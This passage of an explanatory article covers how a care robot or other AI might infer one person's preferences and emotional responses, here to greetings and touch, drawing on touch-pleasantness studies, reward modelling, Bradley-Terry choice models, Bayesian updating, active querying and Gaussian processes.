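# Inferring one person's preferences and feelings to guide what an AI does

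## The problem of predicting one person's reaction

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from what they choose, say and do. Affect prediction, a related problem, means estimating how an event will make them feel. An AI system needs both estimates when its actions affect a particular person, whether it is a robot taking someone's arm or a chatbot choosing between blunt advice and a gentle word. People differ in what they welcome, and the same person can welcome something one day that annoyed them the day before.

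People have begun using robots that need such estimates in their homes. A wheeled robot in Durham, New Hampshire, reminds Brian Marquis, who has dementia, to eat, drink and exercise, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). The robot asks whether he wants to exercise now and tells him to answer yes or no.

Suppose a similar robot, with arms that can touch people gently, arrives at the home of a woman called Mara. It can greet her with a hug, a handshake or a nod. It should pick the greeting that suits her, but it has never met her.

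### What the average leaves open

The robot could start from what people generally like, which includes hugs. In *Why we hug*, Dueren, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 15,049 adults in the United Kingdom, of whom 69.5 percent remembered a hug for the good it did them. Respondents also rated the statement "I dislike the physical sensation that I get when people hug me" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The mean rating was 1.99, so on average they disagreed.

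But the standard deviation was 1.01. With that mean and standard deviation, at least 8 percent of the answers must have been 3 or higher, and the true share could be several times that. So a robot that hugs everyone will regularly hug people who are indifferent to hugs or dislike them. Even someone who likes hugs may prefer one of the other two greetings. Mara might enjoy hugs from her sister and still prefer to shake hands with a machine. An unwanted hug is also a worse mistake than a missed one, because it means a machine has held her against her wishes, while getting a nod when she loves hugs only deprives her of a small pleasure.

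There are reasons to trust the average even less in her case. Dueren and colleagues excluded people who reported disabilities or long-term conditions, the people an assistive robot mostly serves. The volunteers may have had an unusual interest in touch. They were also thinking of hugs from humans, and how much people want touch depends greatly on who is touching them. In *Social touch deprivation during COVID-19*, people rated how much they wanted touch at an average of 70.67 for intimate touch, 43.58 for friendly touch and 20.29 for professional touch. A care robot's touch is presumably closer to professional touch, but nobody asked these respondents about robots.

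People can react differently to the same touch from a robot. In *The persuasive power of robot touch* (Hoffmann and Krämer, 2021), a small humanoid robot patted students on the back of the hand during a counselling conversation. One student liked it and took it as an attempt to bond. Another said she was at first "terrified" because she thought the machine had broken.

### The working vocabulary

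A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option over another, which she can show by choosing or state in words. An *affective response* is what she feels in reaction to an event. Psychologists commonly describe it with two numbers: *valence* (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is) and *arousal* (how intense or activating it is). Fear and excitement are both high in arousal but differ in valence, while contentment is pleasant and low in arousal. Participants in *Situated Haptic Interaction* (2025), a study of robotic touch, rated a touch pattern for anger at an average of 8.06 for arousal and 2.06 for valence. A pattern for comfort averaged 4.16 for arousal and 5.09 for valence. Both kinds of rating also varied with the situation, so a robot cannot assign a fixed valence to a touch such as a hug.

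Two further terms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each action or outcome a number, which the system learns to make as large as it can. A *policy* is the rule by which the system picks an action in each situation, such as "Hug her if she opens her arms, otherwise nod." According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021), one of the method's main advantages is that a robot can learn a different policy for each user.

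Many robots do nothing of the kind. A *population model* is a single model that its designers fit to everyone's data and that predicts the same reaction for every person. HuggieBot 3.0, a hugging robot built by Block, Seifi and colleagues (2022), is a good specimen because its rule fits on one line. In an earlier study, 32 people had hugged the previous version of the robot and rated how it responded when they held, rubbed, patted or squeezed it. The designers averaged those ratings and turned them into probabilities:

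p(g | a) = max(r(g | a) − 5, 0)³ / Σᵢ max(r(i | a) − 5, 0)³

Here, a is what the user has just done, g is a gesture the robot could make in reply, and r(g | a) is the average rating of that reply. The sum runs over all available gestures, and 5 is the neutral point of the rating scale. A reply that people on average disliked gets a probability of zero. Cubing makes popular replies much more likely, so a gesture that averages 7 comes up eight times as often as one that averages 6. When someone squeezes the robot, it squeezes back 81 percent of the time, rubs the person's back 10 percent of the time and pats it 9 percent of the time. The robot chooses its reply partly at random because, as *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* reports, users felt that a robot that always copied their gesture was mechanical.

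The table of average ratings serves as a reward function, and the formula is the policy. HuggieBot 3.0 adjusts its arms to each person's height, stops each joint when it meets the person's body, and responds to what the person does during the hug. But its ratings don't change. If Mara stiffened every time the robot rubbed her back, the robot would be just as likely to rub her back during the next hug. It was still more responsive than many earlier hugging robots, which *Learning and Blending Robot Hugging Behaviors in Time and Space* (2022) describes as using pre-defined motions in a "one size fits all" setup.

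To do better, a robot needs information from Mara herself. *Explicit feedback* consists of choices, ratings, words or corrections that a person gives on purpose. Akalin and Loutfi describe an experiment in which a human teacher caressed Sony's robot dog AIBO to reward it and tapped it to punish it. *Implicit feedback* consists of reactions that the person does not mean as instructions, such as stepping back, frowning or looking away. A chess companion for children, also in their survey, used smiles, gaze and the state of the game to estimate the probability that the child was in a good mood, and took its reward from the change in that estimate. If Mara says "no hugs, please", she leaves little doubt, but she may not say it unless someone asks or she cares to speak up. She gives off implicit signals all the time, but a frown may have nothing to do with the robot. A current project at the University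 of Southampton combines explicit feedback with implicit feedback from facial expression, body pose and speech, and has run studies on the robots TIAGo and Pepper.

### The loop

With these pieces, the robot's task becomes a cycle of five steps.

1. *Start from people in general.* Before Mara opens the door, the robot has only data on how others took hugs, handshakes and nods.
2. *Observe this person.* She says something, holds out a hand, or keeps the kitchen table between herself and the machine.
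3. *Update the belief about her.* A belief, in this technical sense, is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to the different things she might want or feel. An outstretched hand raises the probability that she wants a handshake. It does not rule out that she would enjoy a hug.
4. *Predict her reaction to each action.* The robot needs a prediction for all three greetings, including any that she has never received from a robot.
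5. *Act, and observe again.* Her response to the greeting becomes new evidence, and the cycle returns to the third step.

This scheme still uses the population model as its starting point. The model matters most at the first meeting and should count for less as evidence about Mara accumulates. How quickly its weight should fall depends on how much people differ and how informative her behaviour is, which are both empirical questions.

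In the last step, the robot sees Mara's response only to the greeting it gave. If it nods and she smiles, it has learned something about nods and almost nothing about hugs. It could nod at her for years without discovering that she would have loved a hug, and the direct way to find out is to try one and risk being wrong. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the exploration–exploitation dilemma, in which a system must divide its actions between those that have worked and those that would teach it something. Exploring in a simulator uses only computing time, but here Mara may get a hug she doesn't want.

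Akalin and Loutfi report that people who train a robot give feedback less often as training goes on, because they get bored or tired, and that they give more praise than punishment. So if Mara says nothing after the tenth handshake, the robot cannot tell whether she is content or resigned. Her wishes may also change, which would make old evidence unreliable, and the cycle therefore has no natural end.

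### What she would choose, feel or approve of

"Her reaction" in the fourth step can mean at least three things. The robot might predict which greeting Mara would choose if it offered her all three. It might predict how each greeting would feel to her while it lasted, in valence and arousal. Or it might predict which greeting she would approve of after thinking about how she wants a machine to behave in her home. Often the three agree, and then it hardly matters which one the designers meant.

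A person's choices, feelings and judgments can also point to different conclusions. Hoffmann and Krämer compared students whose hands a robot patted during a conversation with students who had the same conversation without touch, 48 people in all. When the robot asked whether they were interested in a particular course, the touched students said yes significantly more often. They also reported feeling better during the conversation, with a mean valence of 4.08 against 3.67. But evaluations of the robot did not differ significantly, averaging 2.90 with touch and 2.94 without, and neither did satisfaction with the conversation. A system would therefore learn to pat people's hands from their choices or feelings, but not from their evaluations.

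The study is small, and the difference in valence passed a one-tailed test at p = 0.038, which is weak evidence given how many measures the researchers compared. The choice concerned a course, not the touch itself. A questionnaire filled in right after a chat with a novel robot is also a poor measure of what people would think on reflection, and Hoffmann and Krämer suspect that general enthusiasm for the robot raised all the ratings and hid any difference. Still, the result is uncomfortable, because the touch changed what people agreed to without measurably changing what they thought of the robot, and a designer who looked only at agreement would have called that a success.

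### From a wrong estimate to a wrong action

The best-known method for turning human judgements into AI behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers of language models use widely. As *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) summarises it, people compare the model's outputs and say which they prefer, and developers train a reward function to predict those preferences. They then train the model to score highly on that function, often with a limit on how far it may move from a reference model. Most versions fit one reward function to everybody's comparisons and treat disagreement between people as noise, according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026).

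That assumption discards the information the robot needs about Mara. Suppose people pick the hug over the handshake in 60 percent of comparisons. Everyone might slightly prefer hugs and waver, or six people in ten might always want the hug and the other four never want it. If the records don't show who made which comparison, the two populations can produce the same data, and a single reward function represents both as a mild general preference for hugs. A hug is a reasonable default in the first population, but in the second it is always wrong for four people in ten. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, therefore lists the question of whose preferences a model represents among the method's open problems. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) also criticizes the "single, universal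 reward" for this reason.

This makes the greeting a small case of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people concerned want. The robot can only estimate Mara's feelings, and it picks whichever action scores highest on that estimate, so an error in the estimate can lead it to treat her badly even if it optimises flawlessly. Picking the highest score also adds to the problem, because it favours actions that the system has overrated. Suppose that the three greetings would please her equally, and that the robot's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring greeting will then be overrated by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, and more options would widen the gap.

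*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested several reward models trained to predict how people would rate personalised answers from a language model. The predictions reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Part of the shortfall comes from the ratings themselves, since even trained annotators agreed with one another only moderately, and the models were predicting an aggregate judgement when ideally the user who receives the answer would judge it. The experiment covered written text, so it is not direct evidence about touch. But a badly judged hug is harder to get out of than a badly judged paragraph, which a reader can skip. HuggieBot 3.0 normally opens its arms as soon as the person leans back against them, but it cannot do this during a timed squeeze, because its program has to finish the squeeze before it can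 respond.

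## How much people differ in their response to touch

Most research on pleasant touch concerns a soft brush moving along someone's forearm. That is a long way from a hug, but a machine can repeat the stroke exactly, so when two people rate it differently, the difference comes from them or their circumstances and not from the touch. The usual experiment varies the speed of the brush and asks for a rating after each stroke. On average, people like speeds between 1 and 10 centimetres per second best, and their ratings fall off at 0.3 and at 30. A graph of pleasantness against speed therefore looks like an upside-down U, which researchers describe with a quadratic equation:

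rating = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x²

Here, x is the logarithm of the speed. A negative b₂ bends the curve down at both ends, and the further b₂ is from zero, the steeper the inverted U. The coefficient b₁ tilts the curve towards slow or fast strokes, and b₀ sets its general height.

The usual explanation is that C-tactile nerve fibres in hairy skin, which conduct signals at only about a metre per second, fire most when stroked at roughly the speeds people like. *Feel-Good Requirements*, a paper on design criteria for assistive robots, accordingly lists 1 to 10 cm/s as the best range for a machine that strokes people. But *Pleasantness Only?* (Sailer, Hausmann and Croy, 2020) calls the link between the fibres and pleasantness "tenuous". The two studies that compared firing rates with pleasantness ratings measured them in different people, in separate sessions. People also tend to enjoy slow strokes about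 as much on the palm, where these fibres are rare or absent. A robot therefore can't use nerve recordings to work out what Mara's own curve looks like, or whether she has one.

### From the average curve to one person's

Croy and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Variability of Pleasantness Ratings to Stroking Touch Over Different Velocities*, pooled five studies in which 127 people rated the pleasantness of strokes at 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 30 cm/s. Average ratings in every study formed an inverted U across speeds, but only 42 percent of people had a significant inverted U when their ratings were fitted individually. The steepness of a person's curve in one experimental condition also correlated only moderately with its steepness in another. The researchers advised against using the curve to diagnose individuals.

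Crucianelli, Chancel and Ehrsson, in *Modeling affective touch pleasantness across skin types at the individual level*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 123 people at seven speeds of touch and found that an inverted U best described the pleasantness ratings of 67.1 percent of people for hairy skin and 62.6 percent for the palm. In a second experiment with two sessions, the share was 73 to 78 percent. They regard the curve as a stable trait and suggest that it might eventually help identify mental health disorders.

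Part of the gap may arise because each person gave few ratings in the pooled studies. Sailer, Bierling and colleagues (2019), in *Individual stability of pleasantness ratings for stroking touch*, an earlier conference abstract on the same reanalysis, report three ratings per speed, or 15 per curve. People don't rate the same stroke identically each time. If everyone truly had an inverted U, but each person's repeated ratings of one stroke had a standard deviation as large as the drop from the top of the curve to its ends, a standard significance test on 15 ratings would detect the curve in only about a third of people. So the 42 percent figure doesn't show that the other 58 percent lack the curve. Crucianelli and colleagues used more speeds, four of them between 1 and 10 cm/s, which shows the top of the U in more detail. However, they also varied the number of repetitions in a third experiment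 and found no difference in how common the curve was, which counts against this explanation.

The statistical test matters at least as much. Sailer, Hausmann and Croy compared a straight line with a quadratic curve for each of 43 people, using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. They accepted the curve only if it beat the line by more than 4 points. Only two people passed with an inverted U for pleasantness, and 33 showed no clear dependence on speed, although the group as a whole showed the usual curve. The share of people counted as having the curve is therefore 5, 42 or 67 percent, depending on the study and the test. A robot would need a different number, the curve's *held-out accuracy*, which is how often a curve fitted to some of Mara's ratings correctly predicts others that the designers kept back.

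More ratings per person reduce the problem of noise, and Schirmer, Lai and colleagues (2023) collected many more in *Velocity-tuning of somatosensory EEG predicts the pleasantness of gentle caress*. A robot hidden behind a curtain stroked the forearms of 90 young adults with a cosmetic brush, 60 times at each of five speeds from 0.5 to 20 cm/s. On average, people again rated the intermediate speeds highest. But when the researchers grouped people by the shape of their individual rating curves, 43 preferred slow strokes and 47 preferred fast ones. The slopes of the two groups' curves were about −51 and +48 in the model's units, so they nearly cancelled in the average. A robot that relied on that average would choose an intermediate speed for everyone, which would be too slow for about half of them.

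We can't safely conclude that there are two kinds of people, because the method used to choose the number of groups only compares solutions with two or more groups, so it could not have shown that people lie along a continuum. Still, each person gave 300 ratings, so chance is a poor explanation for such large differences in tilt.

Individual preferences also vary within the range of speeds that people like on average. In *Caressed by music*, participants' highest-rated stroking speeds averaged 5 cm/s, with a standard deviation of 2.57 cm/s. When the same people did the stroking, they averaged 7.8 cm/s, and the two speeds correlated at only 0.35. Mara's robot could watch how fast she strokes a cat, but people's own stroking speed explained only about 12 percent of the variation in the speed they liked best.

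People differ in how pleasant they find stroking overall, as well as in how its pleasantness changes with speed. In Sailer, Hausmann and Croy's data, people who rated one speed as pleasant tended to rate the others as pleasant too. Schienle, Schlintl and Seibel (2025), in *Rapid and Unpredictable Shifts in Perceived Pleasantness of Continuous Affective Touch*, had an experimenter stroke 81 women at 3 and at 30 cm/s. On a scale from 0 to 100, the slow strokes averaged 65 and the fast ones 51. The standard deviations across the women were 19 and 21, larger than the 14-point difference between the averages. Whether Mara likes this sort of contact at all may matter more than how fast the robot moves its hand.

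### What questionnaires can predict

A robot could ask Mara questions before touching her. The Touch Experiences and Attitudes Questionnaire (TEAQ) has 57 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. They cover touch from friends and family, current intimate touch, childhood touch, and attitudes to self-care, intimate touch and touch from unfamiliar people. One item, "I have to know someone quite well to enjoy a hug from them", is close to what the robot needs to find out.

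Ali, Makdani and colleagues (2023), in *Hold me or stroke me?*, tested how well the answers predict the steepness of a person's curve. When a machine stroked people's forearms in the laboratory, the six TEAQ scores explained 27 percent of the variation, after correction for the number of predictors. People with more positive attitudes to intimate touch had steeper curves. But that analysis had only 30 participants, and in a sample that small, six unrelated predictors would explain about 21 percent of the variation by chance before correction. When 251 people rated videos of a woman touching a man's arm, the corrected figure was about 3 percent. This doesn't refute the laboratory result, because watching a touch is different from feeling one, but it is a reason not to rely on the 27 percent figure.

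A hug or a hand on the shoulder is closer to static touch, in which the hand or probe rests in one place. Ali and colleagues found that no TEAQ score predicted how pleasant people found static touch from a machine, but people who reported more stress over the past month liked it less. This is a problem for a designer who wants a robot to comfort stressed people by holding their hands, though the sample of about 30 is too small to be conclusive.

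Schienle and colleagues predicted the average rating of slow stroking rather than the steepness of the curve, and explained 28 percent of the variation. Women rated the strokes about half a point higher for each additional point of liking for the experimenter, both on 100-point scales. Those with more symptoms of depression or more bodily complaints enjoyed the strokes less. Women who remembered less affectionate touch in childhood enjoyed them more, perhaps because they had missed it. A designer who assumed that people who received more affectionate touch as children would enjoy stroking more would have been wrong about this group.

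The evidence on autism is limited. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, autistic traits did not predict either the curve or the liking for static touch. Schirmer and colleagues cite a comparison in which autistic people had, on average, a marginally weaker preference for slow over fast strokes. Sensory differences may also involve kinds of touch other than brushing, since Ali and colleagues mention evidence that deep pressure can improve autistic people's mood. If the robot learned that Mara was autistic, it would have reason to ask about pressure and other sensations, but little reason to change its speed.

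### The same person a few minutes later

So far, this section has treated a person's response as fixed. Triscoli, Ackerley and Sailer (2014), in *Touch Satiety*, stroked people for about 50 minutes and asked after each set of strokes how pleasant it was and how much they wanted another at the same speed. Twelve people felt three speeds in mixed order. At 3 cm/s, both ratings declined slightly, with pleasantness falling by about 0.02 points per trial on a scale from −10 to 10. Neither rating declined significantly at the other speeds. The evidence for the decline at 3 cm/s is weak (p = 0.042), because the analysis treated nearly 480 ratings from twelve people as independent.

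The decline was much larger when people felt only one speed. By the end, those who had felt only 3 cm/s rated it 5.66 points lower than the mixed group did. They had also felt it three times as often, so the difference could be due to monotony, the greater amount of stroking, or both. In the group that felt only 30 cm/s, the average rating was −1.12, not far from neutral, but one of the nine participants found the stroking intolerable and stopped early.

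How much people wanted a touch again closely followed how pleasant they found it, but the two could differ. In the mixed group, strokes at 30 cm/s averaged 0.50 for pleasantness and −0.42 for wanting, so people can find a touch mildly pleasant and still not want it again.

Schienle and colleagues found that the decline can begin much sooner. Participants rated continuous stroking every 100 seconds for ten minutes, and the average rating for slow strokes fell from 71 to 61. About two-thirds of the women liked the touch less at the end than at the start. The others liked it as much or more, and many went up and down along the way. The researchers could not predict the change from age, attitudes to touch, childhood experience, liking for the experimenter, symptoms of anxiety, depression and bodily complaints, or the order of the two speeds. They also describe an earlier experiment with two 30-minute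 sessions in which only 20 of 47 people showed a steady decline.

A person's response also depends on where they are touched and what touch came before. In *Robotic Stroking on the Face and Forearm*, strokes on the forearm became less pleasant within three to five minutes, while strokes on the face did not. Schienle and colleagues' participants rated slow strokes about 8 points higher if they had already received the fast ones. A robot that records only a stroke's speed and rating therefore leaves out some of what explains the rating.

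### Who touches, where and why

Suvilehto and colleagues mapped where on the body people allow others to touch them. According to the summary of that work in *Mapping Embodied Affective Touch Strategies on a Humanoid Robot* (Ren, Eldardeer and colleagues, 2026), the permitted area grows in proportion to emotional closeness, and the pattern is consistent across cultures. It isn't obvious how people would classify a robot. Mara might treat it as a stranger, a nurse or a household appliance, and that could change after she has lived with it for a month. Some parts of the body are riskier to touch than others, even when the stroke is otherwise ideal. In *Affective touch topography and body image*, participants rated strokes at 3 cm/s significantly less pleasant on the abdomen than on the palm, face, back or forearm.

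In an experiment by Chen, King, Thomaz and Kemp, people responded differently to the same touch from a robot nurse depending on what they believed it was for. If Mara's robot takes her arm, it may therefore need to predict separately how she will respond to being steadied and to being comforted, even though it moves the same way in both cases.

*Situated Haptic Interaction* shows how strongly context can affect the way people interpret touch. Its 32 participants watched videos of someone treating a robot in different ways, such as kissing or slapping it, and then felt the robot express emotions through a vibrating sleeve. The "anger" vibration, which participants had rated as very unpleasant on its own, received a mean valence of 7.94 after the kiss and 1.50 after the slap. Its arousal rating stayed between about 7 and 8.3 across the videos. In this setting, the vibration largely determined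 how intense the emotion seemed, and the situation determined whether it seemed pleasant. The participants were judging the robot's emotion, not their own, so the study does not show whether a person's enjoyment of a robot's touch would vary as much.

Context also affects how people touch robots. Ren and colleagues asked people to express eight emotions by touching the humanoid robot iCub, first anywhere on its body and then only on its arm or only on its torso. People touched the same region differently when it was the only one allowed. Suppose Mara pats a robot's arm because she can't reach its shoulder from her chair. A system trained on people who could touch the robot anywhere might misread the pat.

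### What a model needs, and how accurate it can be

A model of Mara's response to touch therefore needs more inputs than the touch itself. It needs information about Mara herself, because people's response curves differ in both height and shape. It also needs the situation, including the part of the body and the apparent purpose of the touch, and a record of earlier events, including what the robot did a minute ago. These inputs also interact. The slow group and the fast group in Schirmer and colleagues' experiment would respond in opposite ways to the same increase in speed, so a model that only shifted the average curve up or down for each person would predict the wrong direction of change for many people.

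Even a model with a perfect record of Mara's lasting traits would make mistakes, because her response to the same touch can change from day to day. Suppose people rate the same touches on two days, the day-to-day fluctuations are independent and equally large, and the two sets of ratings correlate at r. A prediction based only on what stays the same between the days can correlate with a single day's ratings at no more than √r. If r is 0.5, the maximum is about 0.71, and half of the variation in a day's ratings remains unpredictable however much data the designers collect about people's traits.

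The robot could predict a person's response more accurately if it could measure what changed. Some of the variation that looks like noise is probably the effect of a bad night's sleep, an earlier touch or an argument on the phone. Schienle and colleagues failed to predict changes in pleasantness, but that doesn't rule this out, because most of their predictors were lasting characteristics, which are poorly suited to explaining why someone's enjoyment rises and falls within ten minutes.

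Until a robot can measure such causes, it should predict a range of reactions rather than a single number. One person may find hugs mildly pleasant every day, while another loves them on most days and can't bear them on the rest. Their average ratings could be identical, but a robot would have much more reason to ask the second person before hugging them. It is also hard to find out which kind of person Mara is by hugging her repeatedly, since the first nine hugs may change how the tenth feels.

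## Learning preferences from choices, ratings and corrections

The robot could find out which greeting Mara wants by offering her two and seeing which one she takes. A single choice doesn't settle the matter, because people sometimes pick the option they like less, out of politeness or because they barely care. The robot therefore needs a rule for how much to conclude from each choice. The usual rule is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

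P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two options for this person, and P(a over b) is the probability that she picks a. The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Someone who values two greetings equally picks each of them half the time. If one is worth 1 more to her than the other, she picks it 73 percent of the time, and if it is worth 2 more, she picks it 88 percent of the time.

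A designer who uses this formula assumes that an option's reward doesn't depend on the alternative, so a hug can't become more attractive because the only other offer is a nod. The designer usually also assumes that choices are independent. If Mara turns down a hug on Monday, and again on Tuesday only to be consistent, the robot will count the same evidence twice.

The formula uses only the difference between the rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every greeting wouldn't change any of the probabilities, so Mara's choices among greetings can't show whether she likes any of them. If she always picks the nod, she may enjoy nods, or she may wish the robot would leave her alone. To find out, the robot would have to include "no greeting" among the options or ask her something other than which greeting she prefers.

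The size of the difference between two inferred rewards is also ambiguous. A woman who mildly prefers handshakes but always chooses carefully can leave the same record as one who strongly prefers them but often answers without thinking. So the rewards describe how predictably a person chooses, which is only an indirect sign of how much they would enjoy or suffer from the result.

### Updating the belief about Mara

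Suppose the designers know of two types of people, with these rewards:

| | Hug | Handshake | Nod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Type B | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Data from other people suggest that 60 percent are type A, so the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that Mara is one of them. It offers her a hug or a handshake, and she takes the handshake. For type A, the handshake is worth 1 less than the hug, so the probability of this choice is 0.269. For type B, the handshake is worth 2 more, and the probability is 0.881. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's starting probability by the probability of what Mara did, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

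P(A) = (0.6 × 0.269) / (0.6 × 0.269 + 0.4 × 0.881) = 0.31

The next day, the robot offers a handshake or a nod, and she picks the nod. A type A person would pick the nod with probability 0.269, and a type B person with probability 0.731. Repeating the calculation lowers the probability that she is type A from 0.31 to 0.14. She seemed likely to welcome a hug before these two choices, but now the chance is only about one in seven.

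These probabilities can mislead if no type on the list fits the person. Suppose Mara loves handshakes and doesn't care for the other two greetings. She chooses the handshake over the hug, which favours type B, and then the handshake over the nod, which favours type A. The two answers nearly cancel, leaving the probability of type A at 0.55. The robot would seem to have learned almost nothing, although her answers were clear. Neither type ranks the handshake first, so no number of answers could lead the robot to the right description.

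### Why a strong dislike looks like an extreme one

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. If two people value a handshake at 0, but one values a hug at −5 and the other at −10, the first will pick the handshake over the hug 99.3 percent of the time and the second 99.995 percent. Their records will therefore look the same for a long time. A robot that starts by assigning equal probability to the two hug values would need about 345 refusals in a row, or most of a year at one offer a day, before it assigned ten times as much probability to −10 as to −5.

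The difference could greatly affect how careful the robot should be. Someone who finds hugs unpleasant can probably tolerate one given by mistake, while someone who finds them unbearable may not want the robot in her home afterwards. A robot that has only watched people choose between hugs and pleasant alternatives has almost no evidence about which kind of person it is dealing with.

The AI would learn far more by comparing the hug with something else that both people dislike. If that alternative were worth −7 to each of them, the first would choose the hug 88 percent of the time and the second only 5 percent. A single choice of the hug would shift the odds toward the first description by a factor of about 19, and a single choice of the alternative would shift them toward the second by a factor of about 8. Mara could answer this question in words without having either experience, although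 people don't always do what they say they would.

### Choosing the next question

*Active querying* means choosing the next question so that the answer removes as much uncertainty as possible. Researchers often measure this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. With a starting probability of 0.6 for type A, the robot has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about Mara's type. It can work out in advance how much of this each question would remove on average:

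| Question | Type A picks the first | Type B picks the first | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug or nod | 88% | 5% | 0.57 bits |
| Hug or handshake | 73% | 12% | 0.28 bits |
| Handshake or nod | 73% | 27% | 0.15 bits |

So the robot in the example should have asked about hugs and nods first. If Mara had picked the nod, the probability of type A would have fallen to 0.16 after one answer, about as low as it actually fell after two.

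The robot should ask a question that the two types would answer differently, which may not be the one whose answer is hardest to predict. Mara's answer to "hug or handshake" is harder to predict than her answer to "hug or nod", because the robot expects her to pick the hug 49 percent of the time in the first case and 55 percent in the second. But much of the uncertainty about the first answer comes from the noise in people's choices, which asking doesn't remove.

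Offering all three greetings at once reduces uncertainty by 0.42 bits on average, less than offering only a hug and a nod. With more than two options, the Bradley-Terry model becomes the *softmax* model, in which the probability of each option is exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the options. Type A would pick the handshake 24 percent of the time and type B 26 percent, so about a quarter of all answers would barely help tell the two types apart.

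The idea has been in robotics for some time. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues presented *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* at a robotics conference in 2017. A recent version, by Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, plans a whole set of questions before the person answers any of them. Each option has a list of measurable features φ, such as pressure or duration in the case of touch, and its reward is a weighted sum of these features. The task is to learn this person's weights. For a choice between two options, the contribution to the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can fix such weights, is

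p(1 − p) (φ(a) − φ(b)) (φ(a) − φ(b))ᵀ

where p is the probability that she picks a. A question is therefore informative if the options have very different features and she might plausibly pick either. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the options are equally attractive and only 0.007 when their rewards differ by 5, which is the flat end of the logistic curve again.

Because p depends on the weights that the system is trying to learn, Schacht and colleagues treat every option as equally likely to win while they plan. They prove that, under mild conditions, the expected squared error of the estimated weights stays below a constant times the inverse of the information, with a small correction for regularisation. In experiments on personalising an image generator, their method needed fewer questions than random selection did. But the choices came from artificial reward functions and from a language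 model standing in for a human, so the experiments don't show how well the method copes with people who get bored or change their minds. The calculation also ignores the burden that each question places on the person answering it. That is reasonable for comparing pictures, but less so for comparing two hugs, because the most informative way to do that is to give the person both.

### Pressures and speeds

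A handshake can have any grip strength and a stroke any speed, and the robot can't ask about every value. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model of an unknown curve, in this case the curve that links a setting to its reward. Its central assumption is that similar settings have similar rewards. A common way to express this is

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where k is the covariance between the rewards of settings x and x′, σ² is the variance of the reward at any one setting, and ℓ is the *length scale*, which determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Suppose the robot can grip Mara's hand with a force between 5 and 25 newtons, and the designers set ℓ to 4 newtons. Before she has answered anything, the rewards of 10 and 14 newtons correlate at 0.61, and those of 10 and 22 newtons at only 0.01. If she then says that she prefers 10 newtons to 18, the estimate rises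 for 9 and 11 newtons too and falls for 17 and 19. The model also reports how uncertain each estimate is, and the uncertainty is greatest far from the settings she has tried.

One reason a Gaussian process suits touch is that it doesn't assume ratings of stroking speed follow an inverted U, which is the average pattern but doesn't fit many individuals. It does need a sensible length scale, ℓ. If ℓ is too long, the model will smooth over a narrow range that Mara particularly likes. If it is too short, each answer will provide almost no information about neighbouring settings, and she will have to answer many more questions.

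Researchers have tried this method on people's bodies mostly with exoskeletons, motorised frames that people wear to help them move. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) used it to find a comfortable step length for three able-bodied people walking in a frame called Atalante, choosing from 15 lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each walk, users said whether they preferred it to the previous one. They compared only two walks at a time because they had trouble remembering more. The program then considered curves of how much the user might like each step length, picked one at random from those that fitted the answers reasonably well, and tried the best length on that curve. At first the curves differed widely, so the program tried many lengths. As the answers accumulated, it tried mostly good ones.

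After 20 walks, each user tried three step lengths, for which the model predicted the highest, an average and the lowest reward, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three users' rankings matched the model's, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. Their best lengths were similar but not identical. The test was fairly easy, though, because the model only had to separate settings it predicted would feel very different. The program also concentrates on the best settings and learns little about how bad the others are, which would be a drawback in a robot that has to avoid hurting or frightening people.

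More recent work has tuned more settings at once. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusted six settings of a hip exoskeleton using 20 comparisons. A session took about 20 minutes. To pick each new pair of profiles, the program added a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward. One profile in the pair got a larger bonus, so each comparison set a riskier profile against a safer one. The bonuses shrank as the session went on. Five healthy people who already knew the device chose the final profile over a random one in 90.7 percent of the test comparisons. This is a weak test, because a profile can be better than most random ones and still be some way from a person's favourite.

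#### The same person in another situation

If Mara likes a firm handshake in the morning, the robot still has to decide how firm a handshake she would like in the evening. Learning her preference separately for each situation wastes data, while ignoring the situation would be wrong if her taste changes. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) tested a compromise, using a Gaussian process that treats the situation as another input. Answers a person gives at one walking speed therefore affect the model's predictions strongly at nearby speeds and less at distant ones.

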